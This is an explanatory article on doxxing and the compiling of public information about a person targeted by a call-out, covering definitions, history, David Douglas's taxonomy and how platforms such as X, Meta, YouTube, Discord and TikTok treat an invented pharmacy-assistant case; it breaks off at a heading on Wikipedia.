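# Doxxing rules and the compiling of public information about a person who has been called out

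## What is doxxing, and where does compiling public information come into it?

Doxxing, or doxing, means publishing a person's identifying or locating information without their consent, usually to expose them to hostility. The information is mostly ordinary, such as a legal name, a home address, a phone number, an employer or a mother's name. It becomes harmful when it reaches angry people, who can then call the number, write to the employer or turn up at the house.

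Doxxing can follow a call-out, in which someone publicly accuses a named or identifiable person (the target) of doing wrong and invites an audience to react. A call-out may show only a face in a video, and some viewers will look for more information about the target. They read the employer's website, scroll back through old posts, search a public register and combine what they find into a compilation, a single record of separate items about one person from different places. Legal and privacy scholars mostly call this "aggregation".

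Compiling and doxxing can each happen without the other. Someone can compile a thick file and show it to nobody, and a former partner can dox a person by posting a single phone number he has known for years. The harder case is a published compilation in which every item was already public. Whoever posts it can truthfully say that it contains no secrets, but the target can reply that no stranger knew where she lived the day before. The main attempt to explain the target's complaint is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information can be inappropriate even when it is already public. The question has become more pressing since companies gave AI assistants web search, which speeds up the searching and combining that used to be the slow part.

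### From "dropping docs" to everyday use

The word "doxxing" comes from "docs", short for documents. Hackers in the 1990s knew one another by screen names, and their legal names were the most important thing to hide. During a feud, or when a member of a group seemed to have broken its norms, somebody would "drop docs" on the offender by exposing their real identity. *Thinking Outside the Dox*, a law review article (LoMonte and Fiku, 2022), describes how "drop docs" was later shortened and respelled as the verb "dox".

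The practice may be somewhat older than that. *Hackers & Hatewatchers*, a short conference paper by Jamie Theophilos (2025) on the history of the term, traces its first uses to the bulletin boards of the Warez Scene, an underground network of software pirates that emerged in the mid-1980s. This fits an account in the South China Morning Post that among people who distributed pirated software, "dox" at first meant the documents about new updates, cracks and patches, and only later the exposure of a person. As of April 2023, though, Merriam-Webster dated the first known use of the verb *dox* in its present sense to 2009.

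Besides hackers, Theophilos points to Anti-Racist Action, an antifascist network that started in 1988 and exposed neo-Nazis, first in home-made magazines and later on its websites. People have therefore been exposing others to hold them to account for about as long as they have done it for revenge, and they have never stopped arguing about which of the two a given dox is.

General newspapers picked up the term in 2011, when the hacker collective Anonymous published information identifying the jailers of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had leaked military files. By then the practice was changing. *Doxing, Digital Abuse and the Law*, a briefing paper from the women's rights organisation Equality Now, connects the change to social media. Early doxxers revealed who was behind a pseudonym. Once most people went online under their own names, there was often no pseudonym to expose, and doxxers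 began to reveal addresses, family members and workplaces instead. Hackers still use the term in its older sense. In February 2026, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on a "dox" from 2020, a posted file that purported to identify the person now running a very large botnet.

### Must the information have been private?

Definitions disagree on this, and the disagreement decides whether a compilation of public facts can count as doxxing at all.

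The journalist Sarah Jeong, in *Stop Diluting the Definition of "Dox"*, defines doxxing most narrowly, as publishing a home address or information that the law protects, such as medical records and social security numbers. She excludes naming someone's workplace and unmasking a pseudonym, though she grants that either may be abusive in the circumstances. Merriam-Webster's slightly wider definition is "to publicly identify or publish private information about" someone, especially as punishment or revenge. Equality Now also defines doxxing in terms of private information, but concedes that some doxxers gather and publish publicly available information. The concession is hard to reconcile with the definition. Either information can be available to everyone and still private, which needs an argument, or the word "private" adds nothing.

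Government bodies have mostly dropped the requirement. The FBI's public alert *Hacktivists Threaten to Target Law Enforcement Personnel and Public Officials* (2015) defines doxxing as "compiling and posting an individual's personal information without permission", so the definition includes gathering information as well as posting it. Similarly, *Mitigating the Impacts of Doxing on Critical Infrastructure* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that the material may be "open source or compromised" and that anybody who can query and combine public information can dox someone. A Hong Kong legal guide, CLIC's *Anti-doxxing regime*, lists search engines, social media and public registers among the places doxxers look, and includes data about the target's relatives and friends.

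Computer scientists and privacy researchers also tend to count compiling public information as doxxing. The definition in *Automated Detection of Doxing on Twitter* (2022) can include information that is public but hard to reach or spread over several sources. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts the non-consensual "disclosure, redistribution, or linkage" of personal information. Under that wording, someone who links two public facts about a person can have doxxed that person without disclosing anything new.

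LoMonte and Fiku object that defining doxxing as any publication of personal details without consent, whatever the publisher's intent, would include routine news reporting. They give examples of people stretching the word to suit themselves. Senator John Cornyn accused activists of the crime of doxxing for listing the names of White House staff, though the lists gave only a name and an employer, as a résumé would. A writer in *National Review* applied the word to a congressman who had tweeted the names of Donald Trump's largest donors, which campaigns are legally required to disclose. Jeong makes a similar complaint about abusers, who she argues cry "dox" to harness public outrage without having to discuss why anyone exposed them.

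Several bodies define doxxing by the poster's purpose rather than by whether the information was private. CISA's definition includes the phrase "for malicious purposes". Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, accepts in *Doxing* that the information may come from public sources but requires an intent to cause harm. This approach excludes reporters and includes vigilantes, but applying it requires knowing what the poster intended. Social media platforms write their own definitions into their rules. Defining doxxing as publication without consent, whatever the source, at least leaves open whether compiling public facts is wrong, whereas Jeong's definition mostly settles that question before anyone has looked at a case.

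### Douglas's three kinds

Most later writers borrow their categories from *Doxing* (2016), by the philosopher David Douglas. Douglas starts from the sociologist Gary Marx's list of seven kinds of "identity knowledge", or information that others can use to pick a person out. The list includes legal name, location, pseudonyms, visible social categories and regular habits, such as catching the same bus every morning. Douglas defines doxxing as releasing one kind of identity knowledge about someone in a way that establishes a verifiable connection to another kind. The connection matters because a name and an address may both be public while hardly anyone knows that they belong together, or that both belong to the face in a video.

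The word "verifiable" also matters because it separates doxxing from gossip. Douglas gives the example of a person who wears a pink tutu to a funeral. Telling people about it is gossip, but posting a photograph of it is mild doxxing because the photograph is evidence.

He then divides doxxing by what the target loses. Deanonymizing doxxing takes away anonymity. In 2012, for example, the blog Gawker revealed that Michael Brutsch was Violentacrez, a notorious moderator of Reddit forums that included voyeuristic photographs of women. Brutsch then lost his job.

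Targeting doxxing removes someone's obscurity by telling people where to physically find them. The Nuremberg Files, a website that began in 1997, listed the names and personal details of American doctors who performed abortions, as well as details of their families. Some of this information, particularly the clinic addresses, was already public. Douglas still counts the site as targeting doxxing, partly because it added further details and partly because it presented everything in a way that promoted harassment.

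Delegitimizing doxxing is the release of private, often intimate, material to damage someone's credibility. The GamerGate harassment campaign of 2014 grew out of a post by game developer Zoe Quinn's former boyfriend about their failed relationship. Quinn's personal details then appeared online too, so the case also involved targeting doxxing. Douglas uses it to explain that delegitimizing doxxing provides a motive for harassing someone and targeting doxxing provides the means.

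The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly firm. Douglas classes publishing a phone number as deanonymizing because he considers the number a sort of pseudonym, which publication ties to a name. eSafety otherwise adopts his scheme, but it puts phone numbers under targeting, together with account passwords. eSafety's classification is surely more natural for someone who is receiving constant calls.

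Compiling public facts can easily achieve the first two kinds, deanonymizing and targeting. The Nuremberg Files show how much public addresses can contribute to targeting. One of the 18 people in mainland China whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed about being doxxed described how he was deanonymized. His attackers searched for his username on another platform and found old videos and photographs of school activities. From the photographs they worked out his school and real name. They also got his phone number, which may well not have been public, though he did not know how they got it.

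It is less clear whether compiling public information can delegitimize someone. Douglas's definition requires private information, and he notes that the material which shamed Brutsch fell outside it, because anyone could read Brutsch's offensive posts on Reddit. Others use the word more loosely. *A Primer on Doxxing*, from the Federalist Society, an American conservative legal organisation, gives as one current meaning the attempt to severely harm an ordinary person by "revealing or highlighting" embarrassing social media statements, which can include statements that were already public. This difference may matter less than it seems after a call-out, because the accusation has already given the audience a motive to act against the person, and they lack only the means.

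### Where the pieces come from

Douglas connects doxxing with an older activity, "dossier building", which a 1977 sociology article defined as compiling, keeping, using and spreading personal information on individuals. He observes that the internet has made this possible for almost anyone with the time and desire.

Zhan and colleagues' interviews revealed four ways that doxxers got information. They matched usernames and photographs across platforms, dug through old posts, and picked up material from acquaintances and institutions. One woman's university listed students' names, awards and activities on its public website, and a magazine had printed one man's full name and home address in its list of contributors. Doxxers also bought data from grey-market sellers, which is how participants usually explained ID numbers and other details they couldn't trace to a visible source. The first three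 methods needed no special skill, and most of the doxxers in these accounts were ordinary users. China's real-name registration makes accounts easier to link than in many countries, so matching may not be as easy elsewhere, but university web pages and contributor lists exist everywhere.

Companies already compile personal information about a great many people, without a grievance against any of them, and a doxxer who starts from a people-search listing can skip much of the work of combining records. Data brokers collect personal information from public records, apps, retailers and one another, and sell it, usually to businesses such as advertisers and lenders. People-search sites sell or give away similar information to visitors, who type in a name and get back addresses, phone numbers and often the names of probable relatives. A familiar American example is Whitepages, which a law review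 article, *Outfoxing Doxing*, cites as a database for looking up other people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Theophilos counts these directories among the technologies central to doxxing, and adds that people have also used them to protect themselves.

### An invented case

A pharmacy assistant refuses to serve a customer. He films the last part of the exchange and posts it with a caption accusing her of discrimination. The clip shows her face but not her name, and it does not show what led up to the refusal. Thousands of people share it. Five facts about her are open to anyone on the web:

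1. Her full name, next to a photograph, on the staff page of the pharmacy's website. Her manager put it there so that customers would know who was serving them.
2. Her employer and the branch where she works, on a professional networking site. She wrote that profile herself when she was looking for a job.
3. Her home address, in the county property register, which records her as the owner and which anyone may search by name.
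4. Her sister's name and face, on the sister's own social media profile. The profile is public, and the sister has tagged her in a birthday photograph.
5. The place and hour of a dance class that she teaches every Tuesday evening, on a timetable that a community centre publishes for people who might like to join.

One viewer finds all five in an evening, without a password or a payment, and posts them together under the video.

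## What did Twitter's 2021 rule change, and what does X's rule say now?

The pharmacy assistant's quickest remedy is probably to ask the platform to take the post down. Suppose the video and the list beneath it are on X, called Twitter until July 2023. X bans doxxing, but under its current rule it would probably remove only her home address from the list. The mentions of her name, workplace, sister and Tuesday class would most likely stay up. The much-criticised expansion of the rule in November 2021 has little to do with this outcome, since it was about photographs and videos.

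### The expansion of November 2021

Twitter already banned users from posting other people's phone numbers, addresses and identity documents, and from threatening to expose them or rewarding others for doing so. On 30 November 2021, Twitter announced that it was adding "private media" to the ban, meaning images and videos of private individuals posted without their consent. The ban applied even if the post contained nothing abusive. Chambers (2021), in *Twitter's new privacy policy was abused in predictable ways, experts say*, reported the company's example of why the change was needed. Users in a country without right-to-privacy laws had widely shared a photograph of a rape victim, revealing the victim's identity, and Twitter had no rule under which to remove it.

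Twitter would act only on a first-person report, a complaint from the person in the picture or an authorised representative, because it needed to know that the person had not consented. If moderators upheld the complaint, the poster was locked out of the account until they deleted the picture, according to The Hill's *Twitter no longer allowing users to share photos, videos of another person*. The rule did not cover public figures, or private individuals when the picture and accompanying text served the public interest or added value to public discussion. Moderators would also consider whether the picture was already public or in the mainstream news. If someone posted a picture to harass or silence another person, Twitter might still remove it under its separate policy on abuse.

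Twitter already banned posting home addresses before the 2021 change and did not treat names as private at all, so the change was not a new ban on digging up people's details. In Michigan Public's *Twitter photo-removal policy aimed at improving privacy sparks concerns over misuse* (2021), an NPR report, Sarah Roberts of UCLA nevertheless welcomed it because it would give moderators extra options when someone uses a target's address or legal name to harass them. Twitter's *Private information policy* (2019) listed names, birthdates and places of education or employment as information that the company did not consider private. It let users share what was already public elsewhere "in a non-abusive manner", but Twitter reserved the right to remove home addresses even when they were public. The same clauses appear almost word for word in Twitter's *Politika v oblasti súkromných informácií a médií*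 (2022), the December 2022 version of the policy, which is in English despite its Slovak title, so the 2021 expansion can hardly have introduced them.

In its announcement, Twitter also said it was concerned about the misuse of media and information "not available elsewhere online", which suggests that public facts were not its concern. The viewer found every item in the pharmacy list elsewhere online.

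The expansion gave someone in the assistant's position a possible complaint about the call-out. The customer's clip shows her, a private individual, without her consent, so from November 2021 she could ask Twitter to remove it, however mild the caption. The customer could answer that discrimination at a pharmacy counter is a matter of public interest. A moderator would then have to decide between them, probably without knowing what happened before the customer started filming.

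### Mass reports and mistaken suspensions

People began misusing the rule within a day. Twitter locked the account of Sean Carmitchel, a freelance videographer in California who covers protests, over two tweets with videos of small public demonstrations. One showed an anti-mask rally that ended in a brief shouting match. Chambers reported that Carmitchel relied on Twitter for his living and had to delete the tweets or appeal before he could use his account again. He deleted one and appealed the other, which Twitter later restored without explanation.

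Carmitchel showed ABC News screenshots of right-wing accounts calling for people to target him. A post on the messaging app Telegram urged readers to "mass report" accounts for showing "patriots" without their consent, and a user of the social network Gab boasted of filing more than 50 reports that day. One person is unlikely to appear in that many protest videos, so most of that user's reports were probably not honest first-person reports.

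Human Rights First (2021), an American advocacy organisation, found the same thing on a larger scale. Leaders of a neo-Nazi party had compiled a list of 48 accounts for their followers to flood with complaints. The accounts belonged to journalists, anti-racist activists and researchers who study extremism. Harwell (2021), in *Far-right activists using Twitter new rule against anti-extremist researchers*, also reported that far-right activists were coaching followers on how to get photographs of themselves removed.

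Twitter soon admitted to the Washington Post that it had mistakenly suspended 12 accounts of journalists and anti-extremism researchers after "coordinated and malicious" reports (PetaPixel, *Twitter Mistakenly Suspends Users as Extremists Abuse New Image Rules*, 2021). It told ABC that it had corrected its errors and begun an internal review. But the campaign continued. The Daily Beast reported that a Telegram account created after Twitter's admission to promote reports against a list of left-wing accounts gained over 2,000 followers in a day.

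Twitter didn't answer ABC's question about how many take-down requests it had received, so it is hard to know what share of the rule's early use the 12 wrongful suspensions made up. But the suspensions show that requiring first-person reports was a weak safeguard, because a protester who appears in a video can truthfully say that he did not consent. The outcome then depends on whether the moderator recognises that the public-interest exception applies.

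This was close to what journalists had feared. Mickey Osterreicher, general counsel of the National Press Photographers Association, objected that a person photographed in a public place has no reasonable expectation of privacy, and that Twitter was inventing privacy rights. He may be right about American law, but a private company can set stricter rules than the law does, as he conceded to ABC. He still worried that the policy would embolden people who already believe that nobody may photograph them in public, and who sometimes respond to photographers with violence.

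Twitter told its critics that it would generally allow pictures of people at public events, such as large protests and sports games, and that the policy had many exceptions to protect reporting. The documentary maker Ford Fischer was not reassured, and told NPR that he wanted a presumption in favour of filming in public places instead of a journalism exception that moderators grant case by case. He had already received privacy complaints on YouTube about footage of police officers at work, including bodycam footage he said he had obtained through a freedom of information request. Carmitchel's protests were public but small, so Twitter's assurance about large ones didn't clearly cover them, which supports Fischer's argument.

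CJR's *Twitter’s new privacy policy could clash with journalism* (2021) reports that James Temple, an editor at MIT's *Technology Review*, asked whether people could still share footage such as the videos of Ahmaud Arbery's murder and the Central Park birdwatching incident. The Central Park video is a particularly awkward example because it was a call-out. A Black birdwatcher filmed a white woman as she called the police on him, and the video made her notorious. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether going viral on Twitter could turn someone into a public figure. If it could, the pharmacy assistant would lose the rule's protection because thousands of strangers had shared the clip, even though she needs protection because they shared it.

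Twitter's critics mostly accepted that it was trying to solve a real problem. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought a narrower policy would have been better, perhaps one aimed only at sexual harassment. Such a policy would have been harder to use against protest footage, but it would not have helped someone filmed at work.

### The live-location rule of December 2022

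Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 6 November he pledged not to ban @ElonJet, an account on which the student Jack Sweeney used public flight data to track Musk's private jet. Twitter suspended the account on 14 December. The Intercept (2022) found that Twitter had changed its policy the same day, and that an archived copy of the page from the day before lacked the new clause.

The clause banned users from sharing anyone's live location, including by linking to travel routes on other websites, "regardless if this information is publicly available", so the exception for public information no longer covered live locations. In the same December 2022 text, Twitter defined "live" as real-time or same-day information when the person might still be there. It said it would act regardless of the poster's intent, except for humanitarian help in a crisis and public engagement events, and would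 automatically suspend any account dedicated to sharing someone's live location. The next evening Twitter banned more than half a dozen technology journalists, and Musk suggested that they had shared information about @ElonJet, according to Fortune (2022).

The timing strongly suggests that the clause was a response to one account. Still, the idea behind it is reasonable, because a stranger can do more with a person's location while the person is still there, whether or not the source is public. Twitter had long accepted similar reasoning about home addresses. Neither provision covers combining facts, so posting a single live flight path would break the live-location rule, but posting a long file of last month's flights would not.

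### The current rule and the pharmacy assistant

X's current policy is *Private Content* (2024), dated March 2024 and still on X's help pages in June 2026. The same text appears in X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2024), which state law required the company to file. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) listed recent policy changes, none of which concerned private content.

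This version no longer includes the live-location clause. X still bans posting home addresses and other physical locations "considered private", along with identity documents, non-public contact details, financial account information and health records. The table shows how the policy applies to the five items if the viewer posts them without hostile comment.

| Item | What X's policy provides | Likely result |
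|---|---|---|
| Her name and staff photograph | Names are not private, and users may share pictures that are publicly available | Stays up |
| Her employer and branch | Places of employment are not private, nor are publicly available business locations | Stays up |
| Her home address | X bans posting it and may remove it even if it is public | X may remove it |
| Her sister's name and face | The same as for her own name and photograph, with no clause about relatives | Stays up |
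| Her Tuesday dance class | X bans posting only those locations that it considers private | Probably stays up |

The address is the only item she has a good chance of removing, and even then X says only that it "may" act. X's stated reason for acting on addresses is the potential for physical harm. That reason applies at least as well to the dance class, since a stranger could learn from the timetable where she will be and when. Under the December 2022 text, she could have argued that posting the class on a Tuesday revealed her live location, although X might have replied that an advertised class was a public event. Today she would have to persuade X that a community centre is a private location, which seems hopeless.

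X illustrates its exception for publicly available information with someone who puts a personal phone number on their own website, where "the owner has made it publicly available elsewhere". The assistant's networking profile fits this example, but the property register and the staff page don't, because the county published her address and her manager posted her photograph. However, X's list of what users may share includes information that is publicly available elsewhere, without specifying who must have made it public. An objection that she didn't choose to publish these details would therefore probably fail.

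The outcome could change if the viewer added "make sure she regrets it". X allows people to share publicly available information only in a non-abusive manner, and says it will act when it believes someone is sharing information to harass. But it is unclear whether these limits cover names and workplaces, which the policy lists separately as things X doesn't consider private, without the condition about abuse. A moderator could therefore remove a menacing post of her name and employer because of its intent, or leave it up because it contained no private information.

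She would do better to report that post under X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), which prohibits encouraging others to harass someone and urging offline action such as physical harassment. Under the same policy, X takes no action against posts that call attention to harmful behaviour and condemn it, where the context is clearly non-abusive and meant to counter that behaviour. A viewer who posts the five facts without comment gives a moderator little evidence of a violation, because he hasn't encouraged anybody to do anything. He doesn't need to, since the customer's caption has already given the audience a reason to be angry.

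X's own figures suggest that abuse is hard to judge. In the last quarter of 2023, X Corp. received about 25 million reports of abuse and harassment, many perhaps about the same posts, and required users to remove 616,226 posts. Users appealed fewer than 10,000 of these removals, and X reversed about 15% of those appealed. X also made 126,154 posts harder to find instead of removing them. When users appealed those decisions, X reversed more than two-thirds of them. People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be much lower. The filing has no equivalent figures for private information because California did not ask for them.

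X's written policy also doesn't fully predict what X does. In 2026, X suspended an account that compiled public records of stock trades linked to Donald Trump and his family. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Stock Tracker Banned By X*, X didn't specify which rule the account had broken. The suspension may have had nothing to do with privacy, so it doesn't show that X has an unwritten rule against compiling public information.

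### Naming an anonymous user

The March 2024 text comes closer to regulating how people connect facts, because X now also bans revealing "the identity of an anonymous user, such as their name or media depicting them". The Advocate reported that X made the change after extremism researchers identified StoneToss, a pseudonymous cartoonist and alleged neo-Nazi, as an IT worker in Texas. X suspended many accounts after people shared his name.

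X says in the same policy that names are not private, so this rule must protect the connection between a name and an account. Douglas calls revealing that connection deanonymizing doxxing. If the pharmacy assistant also had a pseudonymous X account, a viewer who attached her name to it would break the rule, even though her name is on her employer's website.

Attaching her name to her face in the video is a very similar act, and it does more damage because all the other searches start from her name. But "user" most naturally means someone with an account on X, and the woman in the clip appears as the subject of somebody else's post, so the rule protects the cartoonist's anonymity and not hers. The company may want to keep pseudonymous posting safe, which is a sensible aim for a social network, but the rule is difficult to defend as a judgement about who is harmed more by being identified.

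### Reporting the post

The assistant also has to get X to review a post. Anyone may report private information that has been shared in a clearly abusive way. Otherwise, X may need a report from the person whose information was shared, or from a representative such as a lawyer. If the viewer posts the assistant's address without comment, a report from a worried friend may not be enough. The assistant may have to find and report the post herself while thousands of people are discussing her.

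X always requires a first-person report for footage like the customer's clip, and the exceptions are broad. Users may share footage that is publicly available, that mainstream media are covering, that contains an eyewitness account of a developing event, or that serves the public interest. Her complaint is strongest in the first hours, before other sites copy the clip or a newspaper writes about it. By the time she hears of the clip, one of these exceptions may already apply.

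If X agrees that the address breaks its rule, it can require the viewer to delete the whole post and spend a period in read-only mode before posting again. Deleting the post would remove all five items, but only because he put them in the same post. He could later publish the other four again, and X has no clause that treats them differently when they appear together.

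## Which platform rules treat the compiling itself as a harm?

Very few platforms have rules that treat the compiling itself as a harm. Most, like X, judge the pharmacy assistant's five facts one at a time. A moderator checks whether each fact is on a list of protected information, and often whether it was already public. Some platforms protect a home address even when anyone can look it up. A handful have rules about gathering public information, or about sharing it for a hostile purpose, and she could hope to get the whole list removed only under those rules.

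### Lists that exempt public information

YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* follow the first design. They ban sharing "non-public" identifying information, including home addresses, phone numbers and medical records, but allow "widely available public information". The ban applies whatever the poster's motive, even if they share the information by accident.

Few people would want to ban YouTube's examples of public information, which are an official's office phone number and a business's phone number. The assistant's home address is a harder case. Home addresses are on YouTube's list, but hers is also in a county register that anyone may search. YouTube doesn't explain whether a record is "widely available" if anyone can see it but almost nobody has, so a moderator could reasonably decide either way. The other four items aren't on the list. Although YouTube describes the list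 as incomplete, these items would very likely stay up because they come from web pages that anyone can open.

If the viewer urged people to make abusive calls to the pharmacy until it sacked her, YouTube could act under its separate ban on "brigading", which means encouraging coordinated abuse of an identifiable person. But that ban would apply equally if the only information he had posted about her was her name.

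Exempting public information makes some sense. Deleting a fact from one site achieves little if it remains on another, and a moderator can check whether a fact is public with a quick search, which is much easier than judging a motive. But the moderator checks one item at a time. The viewer took every item from a public page, so every item passes, and the exemption protects his compilation however much harm it does.

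### Meta's old test and the Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to have a similar exemption that let users post other people's home addresses if Meta considered them "publicly available". The Oversight Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01 on the Sharing of Private Residential Information* describes the internal guidance that defined this phrase for moderators. Moderators treated information as public once at least five news outlets had published it. They also accepted unsealed court records, professional and business licences, sex offender registries, government press releases and an organisation's own financial statements. They did not accept property deeds, estate agents' advertisements or police reports, even though anyone may be able to read these.

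This produced odd results. The pharmacy assistant's address would probably have been protected, since a county property register is much like a collection of deeds. A home address shown on a pharmacist's licence record would not have been. If five outlets had printed the assistant's address while reporting on the call-out, anyone could then have posted it on Facebook.

In June 2021, Meta asked the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation decisions, for help with this rule, according to Engadget's *Meta will close a loophole in its doxxing policy*. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information* lists the questions. Meta asked which sources should make private information count as public, and whether to ignore those that are hard to reach or untrustworthy, such as data aggregators' websites, the dark web and paper records that nobody can consult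 remotely. It also asked how to treat information that someone posts on Facebook and elsewhere at the same time. If that made the information public, a doxxer could get around the rule by posting an address in both places. Finally, it asked what is essentially the pharmacy assistant's question, whether it should sometimes remove publicly available information because its presence on Facebook created a greater safety risk.

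The Board answered in February 2022 with its first policy advisory opinion, according to Newshub's *Facebook oversight board tells Meta to change rules for publishing private addresses* (2022). It recommended that Meta end its exemption for public information, both for private addresses and for pictures that identify someone's home.

The Oversight Board reasoned mainly that people need time and resources to consult public records, whereas a social media post can bring the same address to far more people far more quickly, which increases the risk of harm. Republishing an address can therefore be harmful even when it reveals nothing new. The target of a compilation makes the same complaint, and the Board accepted it at least for addresses.

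The Board also had more practical reasons for preferring to protect all addresses. "Media outlets" could include organisations with no ethical standards, and malicious users could fake the five articles. Moderators who applied the exemption did not assess how dangerous a post was, so a threatening post could stay up because its source was acceptable. The Board also doubted that anyone could write objective tests to tell harmful sharing from harmless sharing, since so much depends on context.

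The Board accepted that this would lead Meta to remove more news articles and might lead publishers to change their coverage to avoid penalties. An address can matter to a story about corruption or money laundering, particularly if someone bought the house with the proceeds. The Board thought such cases were exceptional and expected Meta to handle them through its newsworthiness exception, under which a policy team can keep rule-breaking content up when the public interest outweighs the risk of harm.

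Meta told the Oversight Board that in the previous 12 months it had applied the newsworthiness exception "approximately five" times to content that broke its privacy rules. Public addresses were already exempt, so many news reports presumably didn't need this exception. Even so, five times a year on platforms with billions of users is very little protection for journalism. The Board recognized the problem. It relied on Meta applying the exception frequently and consistently, asked for published criteria to help moderators identify newsworthy posts, and proposed a separate allowance for pictures of a house that is itself the focus of a news story.

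The Board also considered milder changes, such as dropping only the five-outlet test, putting a warning screen over public addresses, or showing the posts to fewer people. It concluded that these would not prevent enough harm and might have unintended consequences, which it did not specify. People looking for an address will surely click through a warning screen. Dropping only the five-outlet test would still have let users copy addresses from court files, which take effort to consult.

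### Protests at people's homes

Removing the exemption altogether would have required Meta to take down pictures of the White House and 10 Downing Street. The Oversight Board therefore recommended allowing the addresses and images of official residences that governments provide to high-ranking officials, such as heads of state and ambassadors. These officials do part of their work at home, often have state security, and can expect less privacy than other people.

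The Board considered and rejected a wider allowance for organising protests at private homes, perhaps limited to the homes of adult public figures. Meta's definition of a public figure was broad enough to include journalists, election officials and abortion providers, and the Board thought Meta was "in no position to attempt to distinguish between worthy and unworthy targets" of such protests. This matters for call-outs because most people who dox the subject of a call-out believe they have found a worthy target.

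The Board suggested that protesters could instead go to the person's workplace, where the risks may be substantially lower. That is plausible for a government minister, but much less so for someone at a pharmacy counter who has to serve whoever walks in.

The Board came closest to addressing compiling when it discussed how a post can identify a resident without naming them. One of its examples is a post stating that the woman who accused a certain man of sexual assault lives in the house pictured. It added that in a small town, a person's profession may be enough to identify them. The Board therefore recognised that facts can identify someone in combination, but it used this point only to ask Meta for clearer criteria on when a post identifies somebody. It did not propose a rule about combining facts.

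### What Meta changed

Meta agreed to remove the exemption and to adopt the recommendations on news pictures and official residences. It refused to give ordinary moderators criteria for newsworthiness, arguing that the judgement is too subjective to apply at scale and that moderators can already pass difficult posts to specialists. It promised only to publish more about its approach. The Board had relied on the newsworthiness exception to justify removing the exemption, but Meta did not agree to the change that was supposed to make that exception work.

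Meta also declined to commit to a dedicated channel for victims of doxxing or to publish figures on how it enforces its privacy rules. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much journalism the change has prevented or how many people it has protected.

Meta's *Privacy Violations* standard, as in force in November 2026, largely fulfils the promise about addresses. Users may not post someone's full private address or link to it on another site, even if it is already public. The remaining exceptions cover charitable causes, finding missing people or animals, contacting businesses, and official residences. Sharing a partial address, such as a street, breaks the rule only in the context of organising protests against the resident or watching them. The standard's introduction still contains an old sentence under which Meta may allow private information that has become public through news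 coverage or court filings. The specific rule on addresses presumably takes precedence, but a user who reads only the introduction will misunderstand it.

Meta makes an exception for phone numbers and other contact details that the person made public themselves. This is narrower than X's exception, which does not specify who must have published the information, and it seems fairer to someone whose details were leaked or shared by a former friend.

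Meta also bans asking for another person's private address. Someone who comments "does anyone know where she lives?" has broken the rule before anybody replies. Most rules apply only once someone has posted what they found, but this one can apply while people are still searching.

On Facebook, the pharmacy assistant could get her address removed whether or not it appears in the register. Her name, employer, sister and dance class would stay up, because Meta doesn't list any of them. Meta also restricts pictures of people in a "medical or health facility" if the person pictured or the facility that employs them complains. If a pharmacy counts as a health facility, which Meta doesn't make clear, she or her manager could ask Meta to remove the customer's video. That would probably help her more than removing the address, since the video is why people look for her.

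### Rules about the poster's purpose

In 2018, the blogging platform Medium defined doxxing to include the "aggregation of publicly available information to target, shame, blackmail, harass, intimidate, threaten or endanger". BuzzFeed News' *Medium Just Took Down A Post It Says Doxed ICE Employees* reported that Medium cited this clause when it removed a post linking to a database of US immigration enforcement staff. Wriit, a small writing site, uses almost the same words in its rules.

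Under a clause like this, all five facts about the assistant count, and the viewer can't use the fact that they were public as a defence. But the clause's verbs cover very different acts. Almost everyone objects to threatening people, whereas shaming someone is the point of most call-outs. A journalist who compiles a company director's public filings to show that he lied is arguably aggregating public information to shame him. The clause protects the assistant, but it is so broad that no one could enforce it literally. Medium's moderators presumably had to decide which shaming was acceptable, which is close to the judgement about worthy targets that the Oversight Board thought Meta could not make.

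GitHub, where programmers store and share code, bans posting other people's personal information but considers whether it is available elsewhere, so sharing public information may not break its privacy rule. Sharing it with intent to harass, or to incite others to abuse, may instead break GitHub's rule on bullying and harassment. Combining facts makes no difference here, so posting a single public phone number to torment someone is treated the same as posting a ten-page file for that purpose.

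The chat platform Discord bans sharing another person's identifying information without permission and with the intention to cause harm, although its *Doxxing Policy Explainer* defines a "dox" as "the collection" of such information. Sharing one item is enough to break the rule, and sharing a large collection is no worse in principle than sharing a small one. Discord's definition of identifying information is unusually wide, covering names, which X refuses to protect, and anything else that could identify someone, with no exemption for public facts. Discord may also act against accounts that are merely present in a chat community dedicated to doxxing, which could affect people who help with the research but leave the posting to somebody else.

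In the guidelines that took effect in September 2025, TikTok banned posting home addresses, which it classed as "high risk", even with the person's consent. It also banned doxxing, which it defined as publishing personal information with malicious intent. It classed contact details and birthdates, among other details, as "moderate risk" and warned that these may cause harm "especially when combined with other data". Few platforms acknowledge the danger of combining facts so directly. The warning would have done little to protect the pharmacy assistant, because TikTok generally needed extra context before removing such items and did not mention employers or relatives among its examples. TikTok announced that it would replace these guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

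The music platform BandLab also considers how details combine, though on a small scale. Its *Personal Information* allows a face or voice "without any other personal data", which suggests that adding a name to a picture can make an acceptable post unacceptable.

Like X's abuse policy, all rules about purpose are hard to apply to a viewer who posts the five facts without comment. TikTok inferred malice from objective signs such as captions and hashtags, and his post has neither. After a call-out, the only evidence of the poster's intent is often somebody else's accusation, and TikTok, Discord and GitHub do not explain in these rules whether that can count.

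The *Community Guidelines* of Twitch, a live-streaming site, ban revealing other people's personal information on the site, even without malice. They give the example of looking up a streamer's leaked address and sharing it in the chat. For doxxing that happens elsewhere, Twitch does require malicious intent, but the victim need not use Twitch. Its list of examples includes work and school addresses as well as home addresses. If the viewer who posted the assistant's details on X also has a Twitch account, the assistant could report him to Twitch, though she would need verifiable evidence of what he did and why.

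### Wikipedia's ban on investigating editors

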